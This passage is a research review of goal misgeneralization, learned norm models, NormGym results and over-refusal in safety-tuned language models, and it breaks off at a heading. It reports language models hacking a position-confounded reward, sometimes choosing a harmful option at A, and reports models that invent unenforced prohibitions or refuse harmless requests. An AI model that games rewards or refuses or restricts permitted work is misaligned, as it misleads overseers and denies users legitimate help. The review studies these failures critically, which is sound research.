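None of these experiments planted a spurious correlate in a norm penalty and then let an agent optimise against it. In the closest one, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) trained agents on safety costs learned from comparisons and from labels of safe or unsafe. On three navigation tasks with true cost limits of 20, 35 and 40, agents that used a standard learned cost settled at true costs of 27.0, 41.9 and 50.8, although they were within the limit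 by the learned cost. Agents trained on the true cost settled at 20.7, 36.2 and 38.3.

The cause was underestimated costs, not a spurious correlate. Comparisons show a model which trajectory is worse but not by how much, and in these tasks one collision often led to several more, so a few trajectories were far worse than the rest. The learned costs understated those extremes and therefore the average. When Li and colleagues changed the training to push the predicted cost of unsafe trajectories further above the limit, the true costs fell to 18.5, 34.9 and 37.5. Another method, which learned a yes-or-no cost for each step, was too cautious. In the first task its cost was 8.2, but its return was 5.8, compared with 23.5 for the agent trained on the true cost.

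## Is this the same thing as goal misgeneralization?

Li and colleagues' agents exceeded their safety limits because the learned cost was too low, but an agent can also break a norm when the signal it trains on is correct. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, R. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but earns little of R, because it acts as if it were maximising a different reward R′, the behavioural objective. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure.

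The formal test for goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of a trajectory τ. p_agt(τ) is the probability of τ averaged over agents that each pursue some reward, and p_dev(τ) is its probability averaged over fixed rules that turn observations into actions without any goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a scripted path to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for a path that wandered until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so there the researchers inferred the goal from behaviour.

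Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any learned model in *Goal Misgeneralization*. They add the condition that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning a little tuning would get it to do the task well. Their definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally.

### The standard experiments

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran competently to the right end and generally ignored the coin. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, this failure became much rarer.

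Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a wider range of coin positions in all the training levels. Placing coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to learn to go for coins placed anywhere. The researchers also found that the original agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had been collecting coins only because they were in its path.

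Langosco and colleagues found the same pattern in a maze where a mouse had always found cheese in the top right corner. After the cheese moved, the mouse still went to the corner. Letting the cheese appear in a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. (In a variant that set an object's colour against its shape, the agent usually followed colour.)

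In the keys-and-chests task, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test mazes, which had twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

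An agent's own actions can also cause the shift. In a gridworld from Shah and colleagues, apples earn a point, monsters cost a point, and shields protect against monsters. Agents trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around during training. When run for 200 steps, they destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps had seen the monsters disappear and did not have this problem.

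These experiments show that the failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does, since the researchers designed most of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues make this point about their own examples.

### Where the error lies

In all of these tasks the reward was correct. A coin was worth 10 points wherever it was. But a norm model that penalizes blueness is an incorrect reward, so an agent can follow it perfectly and still break the norm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between goal misspecification, where the goal given to the model is an imperfect proxy, and goal misgeneralization, where the model draws the wrong lesson from its training data. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent that behaves badly because of misspecification still scores well on the reward it trained on, whereas one that behaves badly because of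 goal misgeneralization scores badly on that reward too.

The classification also depends on which learner one examines. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns a customer's preferences from her flight bookings. She dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. In both training examples she chose the only non-stop flight, which happened to be at night. Weights of −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights reproduce both choices, but so do +1, −5 and +2. An assistant with the second set of weights seeks out expensive night flights. Although the fault is in a learned reward, Shah and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralization because the customer's choices were correct feedback.

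By this reasoning, a norm model that learned to judge by colour despite correct labels has itself misgeneralized. An agent trained on that model receives a misspecified reward. Reward misidentification involves the same two learners. I think it is most useful to treat the learners separately, because the norm model may need different labelled examples and the agent may need different training environments.

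Suppose that in training all vases are blue and all boxes are grey, and that the robot later meets grey vases and blue boxes. Four combinations are possible:

| Norm model | Policy | What happens at a grey vase | Observation that identifies the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model gives it a high cost and the robot avoids it | The model's scores and the robot's behaviour both match people's verdicts |
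| Right | Wrong | The model gives it a high cost, but the robot steps on it because it learned to avoid blue objects | The scores match people's verdicts, and the robot's behaviour has a high cost under the model |
| Wrong | Right | The model gives it no cost, but the robot avoids it because its own sensors register object type and not colour | The scores conflict with people's verdicts, and the behaviour matches them |
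| Wrong | Wrong | The model gives it no cost and the robot steps on it | The scores conflict with people's verdicts, and the bad behaviour has a low cost under the model |

Telling the cases apart requires both scoring repainted objects with the norm model and running the robot among them. If the robot misbehaves, its behavior alone doesn't show whether the norm model is also wrong. A robot that avoids grey vases despite a faulty model is safe only for now. If its designers continue training it in rooms where a grey vase blocks the short route, the model won't penalize stepping on the vase, and the robot will learn to do so.

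The two faults can also differ. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that misspecification and misgeneralization can occur together. For example, the model might judge by colour while the robot has learned to keep left, because the training vases stood on the right. If a blue vase then appears on the left, the robot behaves badly by both people's standards and the model's. A robot that can't steer around a vase in a cluttered room would behave the same way. But if a little extra training with correct penalties fixes the behaviour, the robot could already avoid the vase and had learned the wrong goal.

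Once a system has been trained, the evidence needed to tell goal misgeneralization from incorrect feedback may no longer exist. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Its training may have contained few harmful requests, so that it learned from correct feedback to be informative whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralization. But the labellers' instructions put helpfulness first, so their ratings may have favoured such answers, in which case the feedback was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. The labellers' ratings of answers to harmful requests would help to settle it.

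### How a sound norm model can still produce a bad agent

An agent usually receives the norm model's scores only during training. If every training vase is blue, even a perfect norm model gives the agent no reason to prefer "avoid vases" to "avoid blue things". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the general point that a policy can fail in deployment even if every reward it received in training was correct.

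The signal can also get distorted on its way to the policy. In many agents, an actor chooses actions and learns from a critic's estimates of future reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 images and found that it valued the end of a level highly whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but all 114 times the actor reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. Langosco and colleagues infer that an actor could follow a proxy even if its critic had learned the true value, but they did not test this.

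An agent may fail even when it can see a correct signal at test time. Shah and colleagues examined an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, in a simulated world with a partner bot that knew the order. When they replaced the bot with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a random policy, even though its inputs included its past rewards. A robot that learned a norm by following one person could likewise follow someone who breaks it.

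Earlier training also affects how goals generalise. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages with different goals. They then gave each agent pairs of objects in 276 new environments. In 90% of cases, a single score per object predicted which of a held-out pair an agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, though nothing in training required this. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first goal, even if the second goal did not have them. If the two goals shared a feature, agents valued the new goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have.

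This suggests that a robot trained first on deliveries and then with an accurate norm penalty may keep some habits from the first stage, although the goals in Brown and Young's work were objects to reach, not acts to avoid.

Designers can avoid the gap between model and policy by giving the robot a planner that scores possible routes with the norm model as it works, but the robot's choice of route then depends on that model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that if a planner's reward model is biased, predicting the effects of its actions better can make things worse, because it then pursues the wrong goal more competently. Bakshi and Bose's planners, which did worse the harder they searched, fit this argument.

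### A language model that learned to answer "A"

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) tested a correct but ambiguous reward on language models. They turned school maths problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and trained models on 1,266 of them by reinforcement learning. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and using the required format. The correct answer was always option A in one version of the training set, and its position varied in the other. Every rewarded answer was factually correct in both versions. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

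When the correct answer's position varied, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 67% accuracy and chose A 33% of the time. When the answer was always at A, its accuracy fell to 26% and it chose A 99% of the time. The accuracy of the larger Llama 3.1-8B fell from 82% to 31%, but the larger Qwen2.5 models kept high accuracy. Size alone did not predict which models learned the shortcut. None had more than 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger systems.

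Some of the models still worked out the right answer but then chose a wrong option. For example, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated a difference of 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A. A check that compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer found this pattern in 19% of that model's responses, while another language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The true rate is uncertain, but by either measure, many wrong answers did not come from a loss of mathematical ability. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the model keep its abilities in this way.

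Only one test involved a norm. Mishra and colleagues asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. When killing was option A, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it in 84% of 50 samples after the biased training, compared with 4% after the unbiased training. When killing was option B, the model never chose it. The model had learned to prefer a position rather than harm, but the effect on its choice was just as bad. Most of the larger models stayed near zero on this question, and the researchers treat the test as a single case study.

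Further training with varied answer positions repaired some models only partly. After 200 more steps, Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose the killing option 70% of the time when that option was at A. On 50 general-knowledge questions, the models from two of its three training runs still chose A about 84% of the time. Checking each label would not have caught the problem, because only the relationship between the labels and the positions was misleading.

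### How rare can the revealing cases be?

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn this kind of shift into a formal problem. A level θ is one configuration of the environment, such as a maze with its objects in place, and V(π; θ) is the expected true return of policy π in it. They compare the true goal with a proxy:

- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
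- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return.

A fraction α of the training levels and a larger fraction β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing. The worrying case is when α is near 0 and β is near 1.

Ordinary training aims to maximise average return, but in practice it stops somewhere near the maximum. Their first theorem assumes returns between 0 and 1. It shows that if training can stop anywhere within ε of the maximum and α ≤ ε, it can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short of the maximum in deployment. For example, suppose 5 of 1,000 training rooms contain grey vases or blue boxes, so α is 0.005. A robot that judges by colour loses at most 0.005 on average, which training with ε = 0.01 may not correct. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.5, the robot's average loss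 in deployment exceeds 0.45. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not show that it is likely.

Their proposed remedy trains against the worst level instead of the average one. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible return in a level:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret across levels is as small as possible. Because the policy can observe the level, some policy is optimal in every level and has no regret. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of that minimum therefore loses at most ε in any level, whatever mix of levels it meets later. The paper's second theorem gives this guarantee, which does not depend on α.

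In practice, a second algorithm, the adversary, estimates the agent's regret and keeps selecting levels where it is high. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two such methods with ordinary training in three gridworlds. One method replays high-regret levels, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. In two tasks, cheese in a corner and keys and chests, agents given ordinary training pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

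Both regret methods generalised correctly in the corner task with 1% distinguishing levels. ACCEL with exact regret values did so in all three tasks at every nonzero fraction tested, down to 0.001%. But computing exact regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level. When ACCEL estimated that return from the best one seen so far, it did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests, because agents seldom achieved a high return there by chance. If training contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary could use them only if its edits could create them.

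The method also assumes a reliable reward in the distinguishing levels, and a faulty norm model can't provide one. If the model judges by colour, a robot that steps on a grey vase to save time has no regret, so the adversary, which selects for regret, would not favour that room. A robot that walks around the vase has regret, because the model scores the detour as wasted time. Training would push it towards breaking the vase. Minimax regret can therefore help correct a faulty policy when the norm model is right, but it can make the policy worse when the model is wrong.

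### The claim to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, claimed to have solved the CoinRun problem with ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the startup Aligned AI. Their agent got no reward information from levels with moved coins, but it did get to see some of those levels:

1. The agent trained as usual on levels with the coin at the right-hand end.
2. It explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins and saved images from the first 50 time steps of each.
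3. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the correct one.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

They then tested four agents on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins:

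| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE without the person's answer, pursuing both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE with the person's answer | 71.70% |

The ACE agent sometimes turned back for a coin that the standard agent ignored, so it had probably learned something about the coin. But it missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, so "solved" is too strong. The comparison also favours ACE, since the standard agent never saw a moved coin before the test. The paper does not test any other method with the same 50 levels, the person's answer and the extra training.

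The scores also differ from those of Langosco and colleagues. Armstrong and colleagues write that a co-author of the earlier paper confirmed that the two teams had used different baselines and considered the new scoring reasonable. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*, reported the result but cautioned that it still had to hold up in real-world testing. Armstrong told him that half as many examples had also led to good progress, and that the company wanted the agent to find the right goal the first time it met unfamiliar data.

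For a norm, the equivalent of step 4 would be to show someone a robot on a grey vase and a robot on a blue box, and ask which one has done something wrong. This takes little effort, but it is only possible after ACE has collected examples from the new conditions and produced the right candidate, and by then the robot may have broken several grey vases.

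## Do agents that infer a community's norms pick up rules that are not there?

An agent that joins an existing community can learn its norms by watching the members, without violating those norms itself. It sees what they avoid and what they punish, but also many things they do for unrelated reasons. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this kind of learning and tests mainly language models on it. Each model writes down what it believes the norm is and then acts on that text, which serves as its norm model. Researchers can read the text and count the rules that the community does not have.

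### Learning a norm in a café

NormGym is a grid world with ten layouts, including a café, a bank and a library. A newcomer shares the space with five to nine other agents, whose moves come from a scripted path planner. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. One hidden norm applies throughout. Agents can break it, but a red cross then appears on the offender for one step, where everyone can see it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model is unlikely to know them from its training text. They fall into four families:

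- **Access** (12 norms) limits where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- **Procedure** (11 norms) limits how or when they move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- **Coordination** (16 norms) sets the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- **Allocation** (11 norms) governs shared resources, for example by allowing at most two agents in a marked zone.

The reward follows the combined objective, with λ = 20. The newcomer earns 10 for each goal and loses 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

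The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. One of the other agents ignores the norm, so the newcomer sees some penalties. At each step, the model receives a picture of the scene and a list of positions, chooses a move and updates its belief about the norm. The researchers then freeze the belief and run three new episodes in the café and three in a layout the model has not seen. The newcomer wears each of three shirt colours once in each set. In every test episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

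| | All norms, café | All norms, new layouts | Access norms, café | Access norms, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 69.4% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 36.1% | 36.1% |
| Deep Q-network (CNN) | 12.7% | 2.0% | 44.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out what the norm was. The best human scores on each of 25 norms averaged 88%, so the tasks are solvable, but this average doesn't measure how well a typical person does. Four smaller open-weight models scored 4% or less.

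For Opus 5, the drop in new layouts is 6 episodes out of 150, and the three episodes for each norm share one belief, so the drop may well be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 25 to 16 successes out of 36 on access norms, which are about places. This drop would fit beliefs tied to the café's floor plan, but the 36 episodes test only 12 beliefs, and the same model improved on procedure norms. All the other agents in the test episodes follow the norm, so a newcomer with a poor belief could also do better by copying them.

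### The deep Q-network's fall

A deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Li and colleagues trained a separate network for each norm, for a million steps in the café. The networks had no written beliefs, so anything they learned about a norm was mixed into their reward estimates. When the layout changed, the version that processed the map with a convolutional network (CNN) fell from 44.4% to 8.3% on access norms. A network that had learned to avoid particular cells, regardless of what they contained, would fail in this way.

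However, the network was also bad at the task. Across all norms, its task success in the café was 16.0%, with half credit for reaching one of the two goals. It waited on about 55% of steps, and in a fifth of the episodes it did nothing else. This reflects poor learning more than sensible caution, because an agent loses 10 points by waiting through a whole 100-step episode but only 2 by reaching both goals in 20 steps through a forbidden door.

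A version trained without penalties had 98.3% task success in the café and 34.3% in new layouts. Unfamiliar layouts were therefore hard to navigate even without a norm to follow, so a capability failure is a serious alternative explanation. The reported scores are not enough to test it. On access norms in new layouts, the network with penalties completed 3 of 36 episodes without a violation, and its task score is consistent with 3 to 9 completed episodes. It may have broken the norm in anywhere from none to two-thirds of the episodes it completed.

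### Rules that nobody enforces

The language models' beliefs give more direct evidence. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to split each final belief into separate rules and label each one as correct, partially correct, a repetition of the task instructions, spurious (neither stated nor implied by the norm) or incorrect (in conflict with the norm).

Opus 5, the most successful model, often listed four or more rules. Of all its rules, 43% were spurious, 29% repeated the instructions, and only a small fraction were correct or partially correct. Of its spurious rules, 41% concerned zones or regions, which is about 18% of all the rules it listed. GPT-5.6 Sol listed fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partially correct. Of its spurious rules, 22% concerned zones or regions.

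In one case the norm was a queue that goes one step left from the counter and then straight back. Opus 5 correctly inferred that agents join at the end, wait for the cell ahead to clear and move up. It also wrongly inferred that they must leave by a particular route and stay out of the queue lane, the doorways and the display region. Many of the false rules concern places, perhaps because the scripted agents take short routes to their goals and leave much of the floor empty. The researchers did not test this explanation, but constraints learned from demonstrations can become too strict for the same reason.

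Opus 5 could hold so many false rules and still rank first because joint success penalizes misses more heavily than false alarms. A miss fails the episode immediately, while a false alarm matters only if it stops the newcomer from reaching its goals within 100 steps. A detour around a display carries a penalty of 0.1 per extra step. A robot that refuses to enter rooms for no reason would be a much bigger nuisance in a hospital or a warehouse.

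The labels for individual rules warrant some caution, because GPT-5.6 Sol was both the judge and one of the models tested. Thirty people checked its scores for how closely a belief matched the norm, and agreed or strongly agreed in about 70% of cases, but they did not check the rule labels.

### Why 173 counterexamples had no effect

At step 40 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol had inferred a rule that agents must not move within a distance of 6 of anyone in another social group. Between then and step 96, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. NormGym punishes every violation immediately and publicly, so any one of those moves was enough to refute the rule. The model changed its inferred rule only after one of its own moves drew a penalty.

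Penalties show an agent what is forbidden, but only an unpunished act can show that a supposed prohibition is false. An agent that obeys the prohibition never performs the act, so it cannot get this evidence from its own behavior.

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) studies the same logical problem in a guessing game. The player sees three items, such as a bat, a seabird and a small primate, and must find the hidden category by proposing more sets of three and learning whether they fit. Suppose the category is "animals" and the player guesses "vertebrates". Every set of vertebrates fits, so the player must test a set from outside the guess, such as three insects, to learn that the guess is too narrow. Similarly, a newcomer who believes in a false prohibition has too narrow an idea of what is permitted, and by obeying the prohibition tests only cases inside that idea.

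The best of 12 language models found the category in 75% of 100 games. Models that more often proposed sets they expected to fit were less successful (rank correlation −0.78). *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar tendency in a game with number sequences. Prompts that encouraged models to consider opposite cases raised average success from 42% to 56% among models that reasoned before answering. One of the two prompts lowered success for some models that answered directly, including Qwen3-32B, which fell from 33% to 10%.

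In both games, a test uses up only a turn. In NormGym, a newcomer that tries a supposedly forbidden act loses 20 points if the prohibition is real, so it has good reason to learn from other agents instead of experimenting. The models were bad at this. Li and colleagues found that the models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents' permitted behaviour. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and their own experience.

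The prompt may explain part of the difference. It lists the newcomer's last ten steps, including any penalties, and up to five earlier steps at which the newcomer was penalised. For the other agents, it gives only their past positions. A red cross on another agent is visible in the picture for one step, and after that the model has a record of it only if its own reasoning mentioned it. But the missing records can't fully explain the 173 moves, because new counterexamples were in view at almost every step.

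Training helped only a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 norms and tested it on the other 17. The best version was trained both to choose permitted moves and to judge whether other agents' moves broke the norm. Training raised its accuracy on those judgements from 53.4% to 83.6%, but raised its joint success on new norms only from 0 to 13.7%. Its beliefs still barely changed after it watched other agents.

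### A habit that everyone shares

A community can also have habits that nobody enforces. Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the other agents an extra habit that never drew a penalty. The agents all left by the same door under procedure norms, and alternated between moving and waiting under access and allocation norms. The model kept its perfect score on six norms and did worse on the other two, both of which forbid a particular door.

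According to the main text, the model never identified the habit as the norm, but the appendix reports that the model appeared to build the habit into its belief when the bottom door was forbidden. It took the pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and right of way, and missed the rule about the door. Both accounts can be true if the main text means only that the model never stated "move once, then wait once" as the norm. Even so, in this case an irrelevant habit led the model to infer a false rule.

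The six unaffected norms are also a favourable sample, because the researchers chose norms the model had already mastered. A newcomer that copied the pauses could still score a joint success if it finished in time, so the copying would not be visible from the score alone.

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found much more copying in *Reading the Room*. Their team overlaps with NormGym's, but the setting is a text debate about exam questions. Two agents followed a hidden norm, such as including a lightning symbol in every message, and gave a newcomer no useful reply when it broke the norm. In one experiment, the two agents also had personal habits that they did not enforce, such as using the word "side". A separate language model, the normative module, edited the newcomer's messages to fit the norm.

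Modules that followed the norm better also copied more of the irrelevant habits. One module correctly identified the lightning symbol but also required a star, "side" and the made-up word "velmish". In another case the star was the real norm, but the module required "velmish" instead.

The size of the effect depends on what the module was asked to do. The simplest one was told to make the message consistent with the patterns in past conversations, so copying every habit was a reasonable response. The two modules designed to learn from sanctions copied less, but their copying is more telling because they had the information needed to separate the norm from the habits.

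Adding a star takes almost no effort, while leaving out a required symbol loses the other agents' help, so copying everything could be a sensible policy under uncertainty. To test this, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced lengthy habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Accuracy on the questions and compliance with the norm both fell steeply for nearly all the modules, and by more than half with the strongest model. They conclude that the models did not become more selective. This is reasonable, but falling scores are indirect evidence of copying, and long, cluttered examples could also have made the norm harder to spot.

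These results are compatible with those for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the debate experiments used mostly smaller models, included norms that the modules had not mastered, and counted every copied habit even when it did no harm. The two studies suggest that copying is common and that a strong model can often keep it from hurting performance on norms the model finds easy.

### When the colour of a shirt is the cause

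Earlier examples treated the demonstrator's identity as a spurious correlate, but it can also be part of the norm. In NormGym, each agent's shirt shows which of three social groups it belongs to, and seven allocation norms depend on the group. Take an agent that leaves by the left door, and change only its shirt:

| Norm | Orange shirt | Green shirt | Blue shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange leaves left, green bottom, blue right | Permitted | Violation | Violation |
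| Orange leaves bottom, green right, blue left | Violation | Violation | Permitted |
| Everyone leaves left | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Nobody leaves left | Violation | Violation | Violation |

Colour is a causal feature under the first two norms and irrelevant under the other two. Under the second norm, one counterfactual pair may not be enough to detect its effect, because changing the shirt from orange to green leaves the verdict the same and only the blue shirt reveals that colour matters.

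Even when a norm has nothing to do with shirt colour, colour can easily correlate with violations by chance. Suppose nobody may leave by the left door, and the newcomer sees two agents penalised for doing so. If each is equally likely to wear any of the three colours, their shirts have a one-in-three chance of matching. If both are orange, "Orange agents may not use the left door" fits the penalties as well as the true norm does. With three offenders, the chance that all their shirts match falls to one in nine. GPT-5.6 Sol's rule about keeping a distance from other groups also relied on shirt colour.

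A designer therefore cannot make a newcomer safer simply by removing colour from its inputs, because the newcomer could then never learn the seven norms that depend on colour. NormGym's tests give some protection against the opposite mistake of wrongly exempting one colour from a norm, because the newcomer wears each colour once and such a belief has a chance to fail. But the episodes also differ in other ways, so they are not exact counterfactual pairs.

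### What these benchmarks leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym simplifies real communities. Its norms never change, every violation draws an immediate public penalty, and the other agents follow scripts. In most communities, people overlook some violations, so an unpunished act is weaker evidence that the act is allowed. If a community punished only 30% of violations, a forbidden act performed five times would go unpunished every time with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A newcomer that took one unpunished act as proof that the act is allowed would do well in NormGym but badly in such a community.

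The change of layout is also mostly a diversity shift. Researchers could test correlation shift by dressing all the offenders in the café in orange and later asking the newcomer to judge offenders in green. Neither NormGym nor the debate experiments include such a test. The extra habits in both accompany compliance and are never linked to punishment.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models apply familiar norms that nobody mentions. Its 550 simulated scenes include crossing a road and waiting in a queue, and each goal can be reached with or without breaking the norm. Without guidance, three language models that planned a robot's actions achieved the goal in 67.4% of cases and complied with the norm in 24.7%. Compliance rose when the prompt named the kind of norm, and rose further when it stated the rule, so the models had often missed norms they could follow.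 The benchmark checks compliance with one real norm per scene, so its scores do not show how often the models also invented prohibitions.

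## Do language models judge violations by surface cues?

The language models in NormGym had to infer an unfamiliar norm from other agents' behaviour. Developers of chat assistants instead train models directly on one norm, that they should refuse certain requests. The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses harmful requests paired with refusals and ordinary requests paired with answers. The trained model then works as a norm model for requests, although its only verdict is to refuse or answer.

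False alarms from this norm model are called over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, meaning to stop a running program. The request would be just as harmless with "stop" in place of "kill", so "kill" is a spurious correlate here, but a model that reacts to the word may still refuse.

Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the training also made models refuse over 20% of harmless prompts that looked harmful.

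### Why refusals spread

Their explanation concerns how training on one prompt affects others. Let g(x) be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing prompt x, which is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises that probability fastest. Training the model to refuse x moves the weights a small step η along g(x). In a simplified form of their analysis, this changes the log-probability of refusing another prompt x′ by about

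η · (g(x′) · g(x))

Suppose the gradient for a harmful prompt has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0.8 with the gradient for the Python question. A step that raises the log-probability for the harmful prompt by 0.10 then raises the log-probability for the Python question by 0.08, even if the Python question never appears in training.

Lu and colleagues estimated this overlap for 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts. The overlap between harmful prompts and look-alikes started high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning, so standard safety training did little to separate the two groups.

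### Refusal triggers

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked for the parts of harmful training prompts that carry refusal over to harmless ones. One such prompt asks for help making a fake testimonial video with actors posing as customers. Making a video, endorsing a product and the words "can you help me" are all harmless, but in training they come with a refusal. Xue and colleagues call such cues refusal triggers and extract them as follows:

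1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful prompt.
2. It rewrites the prompt, changing only what is needed to remove the harm.
3. The researchers submit the new version to GPT-4o and keep it only if GPT-4o answers it. Otherwise they repeat the extraction.

Each harmful prompt and its rewrite are roughly a counterfactual pair. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally. GPT-4o also rephrased each trigger at three levels of decreasing similarity to the original.

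Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused 4% of the triggers. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, but it also refused 96% of the loosest rephrasings, so this result mostly shows that the model refused nearly everything. A more informative second run weighted the refusal examples at α = 0.2 and the answered examples at 0.8. The model refused 71% of the triggers and 45% of the loosest rephrasings, so refusal did depend on similarity to the training prompts.

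Xue and colleagues analyzed Llama 2's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer, on a set of ordinary user requests called Koala. They compared the state at the end of each request with the states of the triggers, using cosine similarity averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. Refused requests were closer to their nearest triggers than answered requests were. This fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation, since the refused requests may resemble harmful prompts in general, as the triggers would.

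For the mitigation, they paired the triggers with helpful answers and used these 248 examples in place of about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The table shows the results for the Llama 3 model.

| | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: ordinary requests (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refused: school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
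| Refused: hard harmless look-alikes (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Answered: harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The triggers greatly reduced false alarms but increased misses. When the answered examples came from the second level of rephrasing, refusals on Koala rose to 54.6%, which supports the idea that the examples must closely match the harmful prompts. The paper claims that refusal rates fell below the original model's, but none did in these fine-tuning results.

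The comparison also probably overstates the method's benefit, because a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems is an unusually poor baseline. Lu and colleagues also trained with Alpaca, and their Llama 3 model refused only about 41% of the hard look-alikes. The two groups used different versions of Llama 3 and different harmful prompts, so the difference in refusal rates is hard to interpret.

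### How much a single word matters

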